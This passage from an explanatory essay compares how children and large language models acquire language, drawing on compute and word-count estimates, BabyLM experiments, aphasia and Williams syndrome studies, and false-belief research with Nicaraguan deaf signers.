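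The speed matters most for the veneer argument. Two groups of children learned the same words in a similar order, but one group initially learned them almost four times as fast. The time a child needs to learn early language therefore depends heavily on the child and can't measure how large a part of general intelligence language is.

The order of the stages gives the ladder argument some support. Children who differ greatly in maturity still go through them in the same sequence, perhaps because they have to know some words before they can work out grammar. But this sequence covers only the first few hundred words of one language, so it doesn't show that speaking has to come before arithmetic, or that a machine has to follow the same path. Snedeker and colleagues note that even human adults, who can use texts and bilingual speakers, seem to learn a new language very differently from children.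 Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, point out that researchers know little about the order in which language models acquire the parts of language.

### Measuring childhood in computation

Suppose the time a person takes to learn a skill measures how far a machine has to go. Years are not a useful unit for comparing people with machines, because a developer can shorten training by using more chips. A better unit is computation, the number of basic arithmetic operations that a machine performs, or would need to perform to match a brain's activity.

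If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, a five-year-old's brain has done about 1.6 × 10^23 operations (five years is about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds), and a twenty-year-old's has done about 6 × 10^23. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. That would be more than a hundred times the five-year-old's total and about thirty times the twenty-year-old's.

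GPT-4 lacked some of the abilities of an educated twenty-year-old, though it should easily have had them all if computation measured progress towards adult ability. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that GPT-4 was not fully reliable and did not learn from experience. It could pass difficult exams, but nobody could have hired it in place of a twenty-year-old office worker and expected it to learn the job over the first few months.

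The brain figure is the weak point in this calculation. Nobody knows how many operations a second a computer would need to match the brain, partly because nobody knows which details of a neuron's activity matter. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged 10^15 operations a second more likely than not to be enough, but considered a range from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible.

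| Assumed operations a second | Brain's total by age 5 | Brain's total by age 20 | GPT-4's training, in years of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1.6 × 10^21 | 6 × 10^21 | About 63,000 |
| 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 | About 630 |
| 10^17 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | About 6 |

At the highest figure for the brain's computation, GPT-4 had done only as much computation as a six-year-old's brain, so it isn't surprising that it lacks some adult abilities. But its exam results are then surprising, because six-year-olds can't pass advanced-placement tests. Choosing a figure that makes GPT-4 equivalent to a twelve-year-old or an eighteen-year-old wouldn't help much, because no person of any age has had GPT-4's mixture of abilities.

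Ajeya Cotra used a similar calculation in her 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. The report estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her six approaches, the lifetime anchor, started from the computation a human brain does in its first 32 years, which she put at about 10^24 operations (10^15 a second for a billion seconds). She gave this approach only about 5 per cent of the weight in her forecast. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much computation and did not produce transformative AI, which suggests that she was right not to rely on the lifetime anchor.

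### Evolution as pretraining

People often reply to this kind of comparison that a child doesn't start from nothing. On this view, evolution was a very long pretraining run and childhood is more like the shorter training that developers do afterwards, so GPT-4 should be compared with evolution and childhood together. Cotra also included an evolution anchor, which counted the computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors and the animals that lived alongside them. It came to about 10^41 operations, and GPT-4's training used only a tiny fraction of that. Counting evolution removes the contradiction, but it also makes children's ages useless for the comparison, because twenty years of childhood add almost nothing to the total.

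Evolution can't have passed on its results as a set of trained weights, because the genome is too small. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold about 750 megabytes. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 400 times as much. The genome can't contain much detailed knowledge, and it certainly doesn't contain English, since a child from China can learn English at four. But it can specify how the brain grows and learns, and what a baby pays attention to.

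Language models have a history of selection too. Chemla and Nefdt point out that developers have tried a great many models and kept the designs that did best on tests, many of them language tests. They liken this to natural selection and conclude that models, like people, are specialised learners. On their account, the search for a good design is the closest counterpart to evolution, and pretraining is closer to what happens to a child after birth.

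Someone who holds the ladder argument can use evolution to explain why models need so much training. Models may have to make up for what a child inherits, and might then learn later skills with as little training as a student needs. This depends on whether a model can get from text what people get from evolution. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, doubts that text and evolution provide similar things. He said at the event that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences described that whatever evolution gives infants "really has very little to do with language" and much more to do with general problems of reasoning and learning. If he is right, a model can learn language without having what a child uses to learn the later skills.

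Evolution also explains how language could be quick for a child to learn and still be a large part of general intelligence, which removes the main reason for calling it small. A defender of the veneer argument could measure evolutionary time instead, as Sutton does, because language came late in evolution. But mathematics and science came later still, so anyone who uses evolutionary time to dismiss a model's command of language also has to say that the skills people spend years learning at school and university are an even smaller part of intelligence, which is the opposite of what the veneer argument was meant to show.

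## How much language do children and models need in order to learn it?

Nobody knows how much computation a brain does, but researchers can count words reasonably well. A child hears about 50 million words by age five, according to the research that Bazin and colleagues reviewed. Developers now pretrain some large language models on 10 trillion tokens, or 10^13, and others on even more. Dividing the second number by the first gives the usual measure of the data gap:

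10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^7) = 200,000.

A child who kept hearing 10 million words a year would need a million years to hear as much language as the model processed.

### How the ratio changes

The ratio depends on the person and the model being compared. The figure below for a twenty-year-old is based on a constant 10 million words a year and excludes reading.

| Person | Words heard | Model's training text | Ratio |
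|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year-old | 40 million at most | 10 trillion tokens | 250,000 |
| Five-year-old | 50 million | 10 trillion tokens | 200,000 |
| Five-year-old | 50 million | 15 trillion tokens (Llama 3) | 300,000 |
| Five-year-old | 50 million | 300 billion tokens (GPT-3) | 6,000 |
| Twenty-year-old | 200 million | 10 trillion tokens | 50,000 |

The ratio also depends on whether we count words or tokens. The table divides the model's tokens by the child's words, but a long or unusual word can take up several tokens. The 24 million words of conversation that Frank prepared for his models came to about 47 million tokens. At that rate, the five-year-old has heard 98 million tokens, and the ratio falls from 200,000 to about 100,000.

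The estimate also depends on whether we count all the speech around a child or only speech directed at the child. Frank estimates that American adults direct about 1,537 words an hour to a young child. Over 12 waking hours a day, that is 561,000 words a month and 34 million by age five, which raises the ratio to about 300,000. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) counted everything people said near the child in eight American homes and found between 2,670 and 3,806 words an hour. The amount of child-directed speech also varies between cultures. Bazin and colleagues cite a study of the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people in Bolivia, whose children hear very little of it.

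*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) estimates that children receive between 10 million and 100 million words of input, and modern models between 1 trillion and 10 trillion. Models may therefore receive between 10,000 and 1 million times as many words as children.

However, a model can learn English from far fewer than 10 trillion tokens. GPT-3 could write fluent English after 300 billion. The 10 trillion tokens also cover other languages, computer code and a vast number of facts. Brenden Lake, a psychologist and data scientist at New York University, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to make meaningful generalisations. Researchers have to train models on much less text to find out how much they need.

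### Training models on as many words as a child hears

In the BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on limited amounts of text. One track allows fewer than 10 million words, roughly what a child hears in a year, and another allows fewer than 100 million, roughly what a child hears in ten years.

The main test is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in one grammatical construction, as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks" do. A model gets the pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Twenty paid judges who took a sample of the test scored close to 90 per cent individually and 96 per cent together.

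The best model in the review by Bazin and colleagues, GPT-BERT, scored 81 per cent on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. The higher score is only a few points below an individual judge's. But BLiMP mostly covers common constructions, and the models did much worse on the rarer ones that linguists use to argue that children must have some innate knowledge of grammar.

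Turning a statement into a question is a well-known example. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is", which belongs to the main clause, to the front: "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" Moving the first "is" would give "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Both rules work for simple sentences such as "The dog is hungry", which make up most of what children hear, so a child has to choose the right rule with little direct evidence. Small models trained on transcripts of family conversations did not learn the right rule. On a newer test of such constructions, GPT-2 scored 65 per cent overall after training on 10 million words, but it did hardly better than chance on the questions. It did no better on the questions after training on 50 million words.

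The models in the competition look more efficient than they are, partly because most developers train them on the same text several times. Ten passes over 100 million words give a model a billion words of practice, whereas a child hears each conversation once. The organisers defend the repetition by arguing that people can remember what they have heard and learn from it again, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers give no evidence for this.

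Only about 10 per cent of GPT-BERT's training text was child-directed speech. A third came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook passages and stories generated by a much larger language model. Some of GPT-BERT's success may therefore depend on a model that was trained on far more language than any child hears.

Feng and colleagues used only what children had actually heard. They took transcripts from 20 English-speaking families whose children, aged between 6 and 36 months, had worn small cameras on their heads. The researchers trained one model on each family's transcripts and others on mixtures, then gave them four tests with simple vocabulary. These are the results for GPT-2:

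| Test | One family (average of 142,000 tokens) | All 20 families (2.8 million tokens) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | 55% | 67% | 50% |
| Judging which words have similar meanings (correlation with people's judgements) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Working out that a new kind of thing shares the properties of its category | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| Choosing the more plausible event | 50% | 50% | 50% |

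The models learned some grammar but nothing measurable about how the world works. Feng and colleagues suggest that conversations at home may contain too little information about the wider world. When they trained models on up to 200 million words of family conversations invented by GPT-4, scores improved on all four tests.

The real transcripts were very short, though. At Frank's rate of 561,000 words a month, 2.8 million tokens is at most about five months of speech to one child. So we can't infer from the low scores what a model would learn from everything a five-year-old has heard. The differences between families are more informative. Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different homes had scores that differed by several points, partly because some families' speech was more varied in its grammar and word combinations.

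### Recording a child's first 1,000 days

Researchers could answer this question better if they recorded nearly everything one child heard. Raviv and colleagues at Princeton University tried to do this in the First 1,000 Days project, using cameras and microphones in the homes of 15 American families to record for 12 to 14 hours a day. They have analysed eight of the children so far, with 1,900 to 6,600 hours of speech for each child, or 6 million to 27 million words.

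They then trained a separate learning program on the speech from each home, in the order the child heard it. Each program started with random weights and received sound instead of text. One part learned to sort each 20 milliseconds of sound into one of 512 categories. The other learned to predict which category would come next, much as a language model predicts the next token. The researchers counted a word as learned once the program had correctly predicted its sounds at least 15 times.

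The most detailed results are for a child referred to as Coral. Her program learned to distinguish 38 of the 39 speech sounds of English and, by 24 months, nearly all of the 649 words on a standard checklist. It needed most of the recordings to do so. With 30 per cent of each day's speech it learned only 80 of the words, and with 10 per cent it learned none.

The program needed repeated exposure even to the full recordings. At the end of each simulated day, the researchers replayed speech from that day and earlier ones, choosing recent days more often. The program learned few words with five or fewer total exposures to the speech, and it needed about 25 to 30 to match Coral. Coral heard roughly 10 million words a year, so her program processed at least 250 million.

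The researchers compare this replay to the way the sleeping brain reactivates recent memories. Neuroscientists have observed such reactivation, but nobody has shown that babies go over each day's conversations 25 times. This program needed far more practice than the recordings alone provided.

On average, the programs reached each stage of vocabulary growth within 22 days of the children they were modelling. But the researchers had used parents' reports of each child's vocabulary to choose the settings for that child's program, which makes the match less impressive. One setting depended on the age at which the child knew half the words on the list. The researchers had also turned transcripts of the recordings into artificial speech, without background noise or people talking over one another. And the programs learned only what words sounded like, whereas the parents reported which words their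 children understood. The work is a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed.

### Children speed up and models don't

A learner could need a lot of data because it starts slowly or because it never gets faster. Children learn words faster as they gain experience, and Frank compared their vocabulary growth with that of small language models to see whether the models speed up too.

He pictures each word as a bucket that gets a drop every time the child hears the word. When the bucket is full, the child has learned the word. In a simple accumulator model, where κ (the measure of how much learning speeds up) is 1, all the drops are the same size. In Frank's "accelerating accumulator", κ is larger than 1 and the drops get bigger as the child gets older. The probability that a child says a given word is

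*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(δ − θ)), with θ = ξ + κ ln(*t* ÷ 18) + ln *H*.

Here δ is the word's difficulty and θ is the child's ability. Ability depends on how efficiently the child learns in general (ξ), the child's age in months (*t*), waking hours per month (*H*) and κ. The 18 is only a reference age.

Frank's averages for κ range from 10.6 to 13.3 across five datasets, three of them American. He estimates that κ is above 1 for 99.5 per cent of children. The simple accumulator fitted badly. It could account for the differences between words only if children learned some of them at 5 months and others at 21 years. In the accelerating version, children learn all of them between 14 and 35 months.

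If adults talked more to older children, vocabulary growth could speed up without any change in how children learn. Frank checked recordings from four other studies and found that the amount of speech changed little with the children's age.

For the comparison, he trained GPT-2 models from scratch on transcripts from CHILDES, an archive of conversations with young children. The full set had 24 million words, about as many as a three-year-old has heard. He then measured how well the models predicted 609 words from the parents' checklists. The penalty for each word fell along an S-shaped curve during training, and the steepness of that curve, expressed on the same scale as κ, was about 1.

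The models went through the same text up to 20 times in this training, which no child does. So Frank trained another 180 models on 18 different amounts of text, from half a million to 24 million words, and again found no speeding up. He also applied the method he had used for the models to the children's data, in case the difference in methods had affected the results. The typical κ for a word was about 8 in one of the American data sets and 10 in another.

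His results also help to explain why models need so much text. The average penalty for a model trained on *D* words follows a scaling law:

*L* = *E* + *B* ÷ *D*^β,

where *E* is the penalty that would remain with unlimited data, and *B* and β are constants. Frank estimated β at about 0.32. Doubling the amount of text therefore removes about 20 per cent of the penalty that more data can remove, however much the model has already read. If that continued, removing 90 per cent of it would take about 1,300 times as much text. On the same measure, a child removes a larger share with each doubling as they get older.

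It is more certain that κ is above 1 in children than how large it is. The estimate of 10.6 counts a child's experience from birth. If word learning starts at about eight months, when infants can pick words out of speech, then experience quadruples between 12 and 24 months instead of doubling, and the same growth gives a κ of about 5. Some of the speeding up may also come from children becoming more talkative, because the data are parents' reports.

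The main limit on the models' side is that GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. A model trained on far more text can use a new word correctly after seeing it once in a prompt. This in-context learning looks like the improvement that children show, but Frank points out that it typically appears only after a model has seen vastly more text than a child hears. It therefore can't explain how a model could learn its first language from a child's input. Frank offers the speeding up of children's learning as one possible explanation of the data gap, but he has not shown that it is the cause.

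### Why do children need so much less?

Frank discussed possible causes of the data gap in a 2023 article, *Bridging the Data Gap Between Children and Large Language Models*. Children may start with useful innate knowledge, they connect words with what they see and touch, and they learn by talking with other people. Some of the gap may also come from differences in how researchers test children and models. In *Constructing Language*, Rowland and colleagues (2025) put more emphasis on how children actively build a language from what they hear and experience, while their minds and bodies are still developing. They offer this as a framework for future theories and don't estimate how much of the gap it explains.

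BabyLM is the closest thing to a test of whether learning language requires innate structure. Its models have no built-in rules of grammar. If one learned language as well as a child does, from the input a child gets, it would show that such rules are unnecessary. None has done so yet, but this doesn't prove that the rules are necessary, because the models lack many other things that children have. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the results don't settle the question. They also note that most BabyLM models tend to generalise from superficial patterns, such as whether "the" comes before "a", when a grammatical rule would fit the examples equally well. Children who did the same would often learn the wrong rules.

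*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* describes a neural network that learned from 61 hours of video, recorded by a camera on the child's head when the child was between 6 and 25 months old. The network received still images with transcripts of what people were saying, and it learned to match many everyday words to the right objects. The recordings covered less than 1 per cent of the child's waking experience over that period, assuming 12 waking hours a day. A fairly simple network can therefore learn what some words refer to from very little data. But the study didn't test whether pictures reduce the amount of language a model needs to learn grammar.

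Research on larger collections of video has been less encouraging. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) sets out a benchmark for learning to connect words and images from video filmed from a child's point of view. A Turkish news article, DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, reports that the benchmark uses about 1,000 hours of recordings and that leading models did worse than expected on this messy footage, compared with tidy, edited data. In the second BabyLM challenge, none of the entries that learned from both images and text beat the organisers' own models. Children born blind learn to speak, so seeing what words refer to can't be essential, although these children can still touch things and talk to people.

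Researchers have tested part of the social explanation by training models on different kinds of text. Child-directed speech seems to help children learn English more than overheard speech does, but it makes no consistent difference for models. In one comparison that Bazin and colleagues describe, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words from CHILDES got the same score on BLiMP as those trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. A transcript, however, includes only the words of a conversation. A parent can notice that a toddler is looking at a spoon, say "spoon" and wait for a reply, while a model trained on the transcript has no part in that exchange. These experiments therefore don't show whether conversation helps children learn from less language.

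The evidence on active learning is also indirect. Babies explore a toy more after it does something surprising, so they have some control over what they learn next. BabyLM entrants have tried ordering a model's training text in two ways. Arranging it by hand from easy to hard, for example by sentence length, didn't reliably help. Using the model's own predictions to select what it trained on had a larger effect, although these methods may be unlike anything children do. Nobody has yet closed the gap between models and children by having a model select its own training data.

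BLiMP is easier for models in one respect, because it lets them compare two sentences, while people can usually tell that a single sentence is wrong without seeing a correct version. In other respects, researchers may set models a harder task than they set children. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs of sentences, too many for most five-year-olds, so the human scores come from adults, whose grammar is better than a five-year-old's. Frank used the same method for children and models, which suggests that differences in measurement don't explain why children speed up and models don't. No similar study has compared grammar in five-year-olds and models trained on 50 million words.

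### What the data gap rules out

Current training methods don't achieve human-level learning of language. The best evidence is that GPT-BERT did worse than adults after training on 100 million words, twice what a five-year-old has heard. The ratio of 200,000 is more striking, but it is based on a lot of text that a model may not need in order to learn a language.

The gap remains large even under assumptions that favor the models. If we count everything a person hears by age twenty and assume that the brain goes over it 30 times, as Coral's program did, the total is 6 billion words. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has had about 1,700 times as much practice. Innate knowledge may explain why people need so much less experience, but that wouldn't reduce the amount that models need.

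The data gap doesn't change whether a model performs at a human level, because good English is just as good if the model read trillions of words to learn it. For a widely spoken language, developers can make up for inefficient learning by collecting more text.

BabyBabelLM, a collection of text suitable for training child-like models, covers more than 45 languages, but it has only about a million words for each of the languages with the least material. A child who hears 10 million words a year hears that many in five or six weeks. Children who grow up with these languages learn to speak them normally, but a model trained on so little text would have to rely heavily on what it had already learned from other languages.

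## In people, does language bring general intelligence with it?

Nearly everyone who speaks fluently can also count, plan ahead and guess what other people are thinking. The ladder argument depends on this being more than a coincidence, because it takes mastery of language as a sign that the other abilities will soon follow. Studying most adults can't settle whether the abilities are linked, because they acquired all of them while growing up. Researchers have therefore studied which parts of the brain people use for different tasks, as well as unusual people who have good language but poor reasoning, or the reverse.

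Language is not sufficient for general intelligence if some people speak fluently but reason badly, and it is not necessary if some people reason well without it. The evidence on sufficiency is much clearer than the evidence on necessity.

### The brain's language network

In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue that people use language to share their thoughts and don't need it to think. Much of their evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen to estimate which brain areas are working harder.

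Researchers begin by finding each volunteer's language areas. The volunteer reads or hears sentences, and then something similar but meaningless, such as a list of invented words like "blunker" and "stowlaf". The areas that respond more strongly to the sentences make up the language network, which lies mainly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. It is active when people listen, read, speak or write, and it also responds to sign language. It responds more to sentences than to lists of unconnected real words, so it seems to deal with grammar as well as the meanings of words.

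The volunteer then does other tasks in the scanner. The language network is largely inactive while people do mathematics, solve logic problems, hold things in working memory, read computer code or think about what somebody else believes. Much of this thinking relies on two other networks: the multiple demand network, which is active during many kinds of difficult problem, and the theory of mind network, which is active when people reason about other minds. Some researchers have used this separation to distinguish formal from functional competence in language models.

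These experiments are good evidence that adults don't solve equations with the brain system they use for sentences, but weaker evidence about how adults became able to solve equations. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, point out that people process sounds and grammar in a more specialised way as they gain practice. A brain could therefore end up with separate areas for language and reasoning even if language had helped to shape the reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that the separation is already present in young children. Researchers have found areas selective for language by age four, but fMRI is difficult with toddlers, so little is known about the period when children first connect words with meanings.

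In a published rejoinder, *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull argues the opposite, that language creates thoughts. He draws on aesthetics and linguistic theory, so he mostly disagrees about what language is and doesn't challenge the scans.

### Arithmetic without grammar

Studying people with brain damage can show whether adults need language for a task, which brain scans alone can't do. Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues tested three men in their fifties with severe aphasia and extensive damage to the left hemisphere.

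The researchers chose language and arithmetic tasks in which the order and grouping of the parts matter. "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man" contain the same words, so a listener needs grammar to tell who died. Similarly, 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers, but their order changes the answer. Brackets in a calculation resemble a clause inside a sentence. Someone who ignores the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6.

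| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching spoken reversible sentences to pictures (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Naming pictures aloud (out of 60) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Addition (out of 20) | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Subtraction (out of 20) | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Multiplication (out of 20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Division (out of 20) | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Subtraction in both orders (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
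| Sums where brackets change the answer (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The men made many mistakes on the bracket problems, but they worked from left to right only seven times in total. They could also keep extending a series of numbers between 1 and 2, though none of them could build a new clause. The other two men did well too, so S.O.'s advanced mathematical training as a university professor does not seem to explain the results. He was also the weakest of the three at multiplication and division.

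All three men still understood many single words, each matching at least 60 of 66 spoken words to the right picture. S.A. and S.O. had trouble with number words, but all three made no errors with written digits on the basic tests. The study therefore shows that adults can calculate without working grammar and probably without number words, but because the men relied on Arabic numerals, it doesn't show that adults can calculate without any learned symbols.

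*Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* describes a wide body of research in which a high proportion of people with aphasia had substantial difficulty with numbers. According to *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, earlier studies consistently linked global aphasia, the most severe form, with the worst numerical problems. These findings are compatible with Varley's results, because one stroke can damage neighbouring brain areas that do different jobs. The three men who lost their grammar but kept their arithmetic still show that an adult can do arithmetic without grammar, however rare such people are.

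The same difficulty affects the evidence that aphasia damages reasoning. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, gave people with aphasia tests that involve little or no speaking. In one, they had to say what was missing from a picture, and in another, arrange pictures into a story. They had more trouble with the second, which needs more reasoning. People with the most severe language problems did especially badly at a card-sorting game in which the player has to work out an unstated rule and notice when it changes.

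Lupyan and colleagues take these results as evidence that language supports seemingly non-verbal reasoning, perhaps because people silently talk themselves through a problem. They add that healthy volunteers get worse at learning rules and at attending to one feature of an object, such as its colour, when researchers interfere with their use of language. Fedorenko and colleagues argue that brain damage can impair language and other abilities together because the language areas lie close to other high-level systems. They also cite people with severe aphasia who reason normally about logic, causes and other people's beliefs. These patients suggest that adults can solve many puzzles without talking themselves through them, though doing so may well be faster.

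### Fluent language and low general ability

Williams syndrome is the best-known case of good language with low general ability. It is a rare genetic condition in which a person is missing about 25 genes from one copy of chromosome 7. People with the syndrome usually have an IQ of around 50 to 60 and great difficulty with drawing, construction and numbers, yet many are talkative and have striking vocabularies. In the 1980s and 1990s, Ursula Bellugi and her colleagues at the Salk Institute described an eighteen-year-old with an IQ of 49 who could describe an elephant vividly, but whose drawing of one was a scatter of disconnected parts.

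Children with Williams syndrome usually begin talking late, and their grammar tends to be about as good as one would expect from their mental age. Some writers had concluded that people with the syndrome had normal grammar and very little general intelligence, but later researchers found that this was too simple. In a 1997 article subtitled "How Intact Is 'Intact'?", Annette Karmiloff-Smith and her colleagues reported that English speakers with the syndrome had trouble understanding complex sentences, and that French speakers were worse than much younger children at giving invented nouns the right gender.

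The comparison group had also made the language of people with Williams syndrome look better. Bellugi's team compared them with people with Down syndrome of similar age and IQ, but people with Down syndrome often have more trouble with grammar than with other tasks. Fedorenko and colleagues write that language in both syndromes is close to typical and that any deficits leave the basic abilities intact. That description is generous for Williams syndrome and more doubtful for Down syndrome.

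Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli described a more extreme case, a man called Christopher, in *The Mind of a Savant* (1995). He had brain damage from early in life and couldn't look after himself, but he could read, write or speak about fifteen to twenty languages. His scores on non-verbal intelligence tests ranged from about 40 to the mid-70s, while his verbal scores were roughly average.

Christopher picked up words and word endings extraordinarily quickly, but he was much weaker at sentence structure, and his foreign sentences often followed English word order. He translated word by word and sometimes produced nonsense without noticing. Smith and Tsimpli also taught him an invented language that marked emphasis by adding an ending to the third word of a sentence, a rule that no human language has. Neither he nor a group of university students worked out the rule. A person with strong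 general reasoning might have treated it as a counting puzzle, so the students' failure suggests that people don't learn a language the way they solve puzzles.

The corrections weaken the claim that language develops independently of everything else. An adult with Williams syndrome may reason about as well as a typical child of six or seven, and most children speak fluently at that age. Christopher reached a mental age of about nine on one test. None of these cases shows that someone could learn a language with less general ability than a typical five-year-old.

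The early claims about perfect grammar didn't need to be right to show that language isn't sufficient for general intelligence. These people hold conversations in full sentences, as five-year-olds do, but decades of fluent speech have not given them an ordinary adult's ability to reason, calculate or live independently. Fedorenko and colleagues mention others who, after brain damage, can no longer reason or solve problems but keep full command of language.

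### Poor language and good reasoning

About 7 per cent of children have developmental language disorder. They have lasting trouble with vocabulary, grammar or both, and no condition such as deafness or autism explains it. Some of them reason as well as other children on nonverbal tests, which is roughly the reverse of the pattern in Williams syndrome.

Researchers used to define the disorder in a way that exaggerated this contrast. For many years, they included only children whose non-verbal scores were in the normal range, so the children in their studies always had poor language and adequate reasoning. Even then, these children's non-verbal scores were lower on average than other children's. In 2017, a large panel of specialists agreed that the diagnosis no longer required a gap between verbal and non-verbal ability.

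*The role of language in mathematical development* (Donlan, Cowan and colleagues, 2007) compared 48 eight-year-olds who had language impairments with 55 children of the same age and 55 younger children with similar language skills. The children with impairments had severe problems reciting number words in order and doing basic calculations. But they came close to others their age in understanding the principles of arithmetic, such as that adding two numbers in either order gives the same total.

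Varley and colleagues see such differences as a sign that a child doesn't have to build mathematical structure out of grammar. That is reasonable for the principles of arithmetic, but the problems with counting and calculation suggest that children rely on language for other parts of it. All of these children had some language, so they can't show what would happen without it.

### Losing language and never having it

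The main gap in the argument from aphasia is that Varley's patients had grown up with normal brains, so they might have needed language to learn arithmetic even if they no longer needed it to calculate. Varley and her colleagues made this point in their article, as did *The Psychologist* soon after the results appeared. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (Leivada, Dentella and Murphy, 2023) raises a similar objection to evidence from brain imaging, since adults can use separate mechanisms for language and thought without having developed them separately.

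People may need language to develop general intelligence, even if they can later think without it. Studying adults who grew up with language can't show whether they needed it, so researchers have to study people who went without it while growing up.

This is possible because some deaf people spend years, or their whole lives, without a language they can fully perceive. Between 90 and 95 per cent of deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language. Some of these children first encounter a language they can fully perceive at school. Others never do, and they invent their own gestures, known as homesign, to communicate with their families. Homesign can have something like grammar, but the hearing relatives use it only with the deaf person and never fully share it.

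| Group | When language was missing or impaired | Can the group show whether an ability needs language to develop? |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults in a scanner | Never | No |
| Adults with aphasia | After they had learned the ability | No |
| People with Williams syndrome, and Christopher | Never entirely | No, but they show whether language is sufficient |
| Children with developmental language disorder | Throughout childhood, in part | Partly |
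| Deaf people who learned to sign late | The early years | Yes, if other experiences were similar |
| Adult homesigners | Their whole lives | Yes, with the same condition |

The condition in the last two rows is hard to meet, because a child who can't understand anyone also misses stories, explanations, gossip and usually school.

### Understanding that someone else is wrong

*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes studies of deaf children with hearing parents. The children's delay in understanding false beliefs matched their delay in language. This was true even on tests that used as few words as possible, which suggests that the children were not just failing to follow the instructions. Those who did better had larger vocabularies and a better grasp of sentences such as "she thought that the toy was in the box".

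A natural experiment began in Nicaragua in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when deaf children who had no shared language came together at an expanded school in Managua and began to create one. The first group had no older signers to learn from. The second group learned from the first and developed a richer language with more signs for thinking and knowing.

Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, tested adults and adolescents from both cohorts over two years. The task, as Scientific American described it, resembled the test with the moved marble but used pictures of two boys and a toy. To finish the story, the signers chose between a picture of the returning boy looking for the toy where he had left it and one of him looking in its new place. The second cohort did better, although the first was older and had more experience of other people. Over the two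 years, the first cohort started using more signs for mental states, and their understanding of false beliefs improved too.

That improvement is the most persuasive part of the study, because it occurred in the same people, long after their brains had matured. But learning the new signs was not randomly assigned. Signers who spent more time talking about other people's thoughts would have learned more words for those thoughts and also had more practice at understanding them.

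Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, went further by testing adults who had never acquired a shared language. They also tried to separate the effects of language from those of schooling by including hearing Nicaraguans who had grown up speaking Spanish but had little or no schooling.

Their method needed little explanation. Each participant saw plates holding one, two and four cookies, chose the plate with four, and discovered that those four were ceramic fakes. A newcomer then arrived, and the participant could earn money by predicting which plate the newcomer would choose. Someone who understands false beliefs should predict the plate with the four fakes. In a second task, participants opened a matchbox and found a key inside, then predicted whether a newcomer would pair the box with something to light or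 something to unlock.

| | Homesigners | First-cohort signers | Hearing Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Average time at school | 0.5 years | 10.5 years | 0.4 years |
| Shared language | None | New sign language, from age 2–5 | Spanish, from birth |
| Passed the cookie task | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Passed the matchbox task | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The homesigners seem to have understood the task, because their wrong answers were consistent. Whenever they were wrong, they had predicted that the newcomer would choose as if he knew the truth. They also passed simpler tests, such as saying what another person could see from the other side of a table, so they knew that other people see different things. But decades of watching people had apparently not taught them that others can be mistaken.

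The comparison between homesigners and Spanish speakers is the most useful, since both groups had almost no schooling, but it involves only twelve people. If the four passes on the cookie task had been distributed at random, all four homesigners would have failed about 14 per cent of the time. Half of the Spanish speakers also failed the task despite a lifetime of language, and it is hard to believe that they didn't know people could be wrong. Gagne and Coppola suggest that schooling and contact with unfamiliar people may matter as well. They also mention that deaf people may expect a hearing person to know things that they don't, which would produce the same wrong answers.

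Five of the six signers had taken the same tasks about ten years earlier and had not improved since. This fits poorly with the gains Pyers and Senghas found over two years, unless those gains depended on the picture task or on the new signs people were learning at the time.

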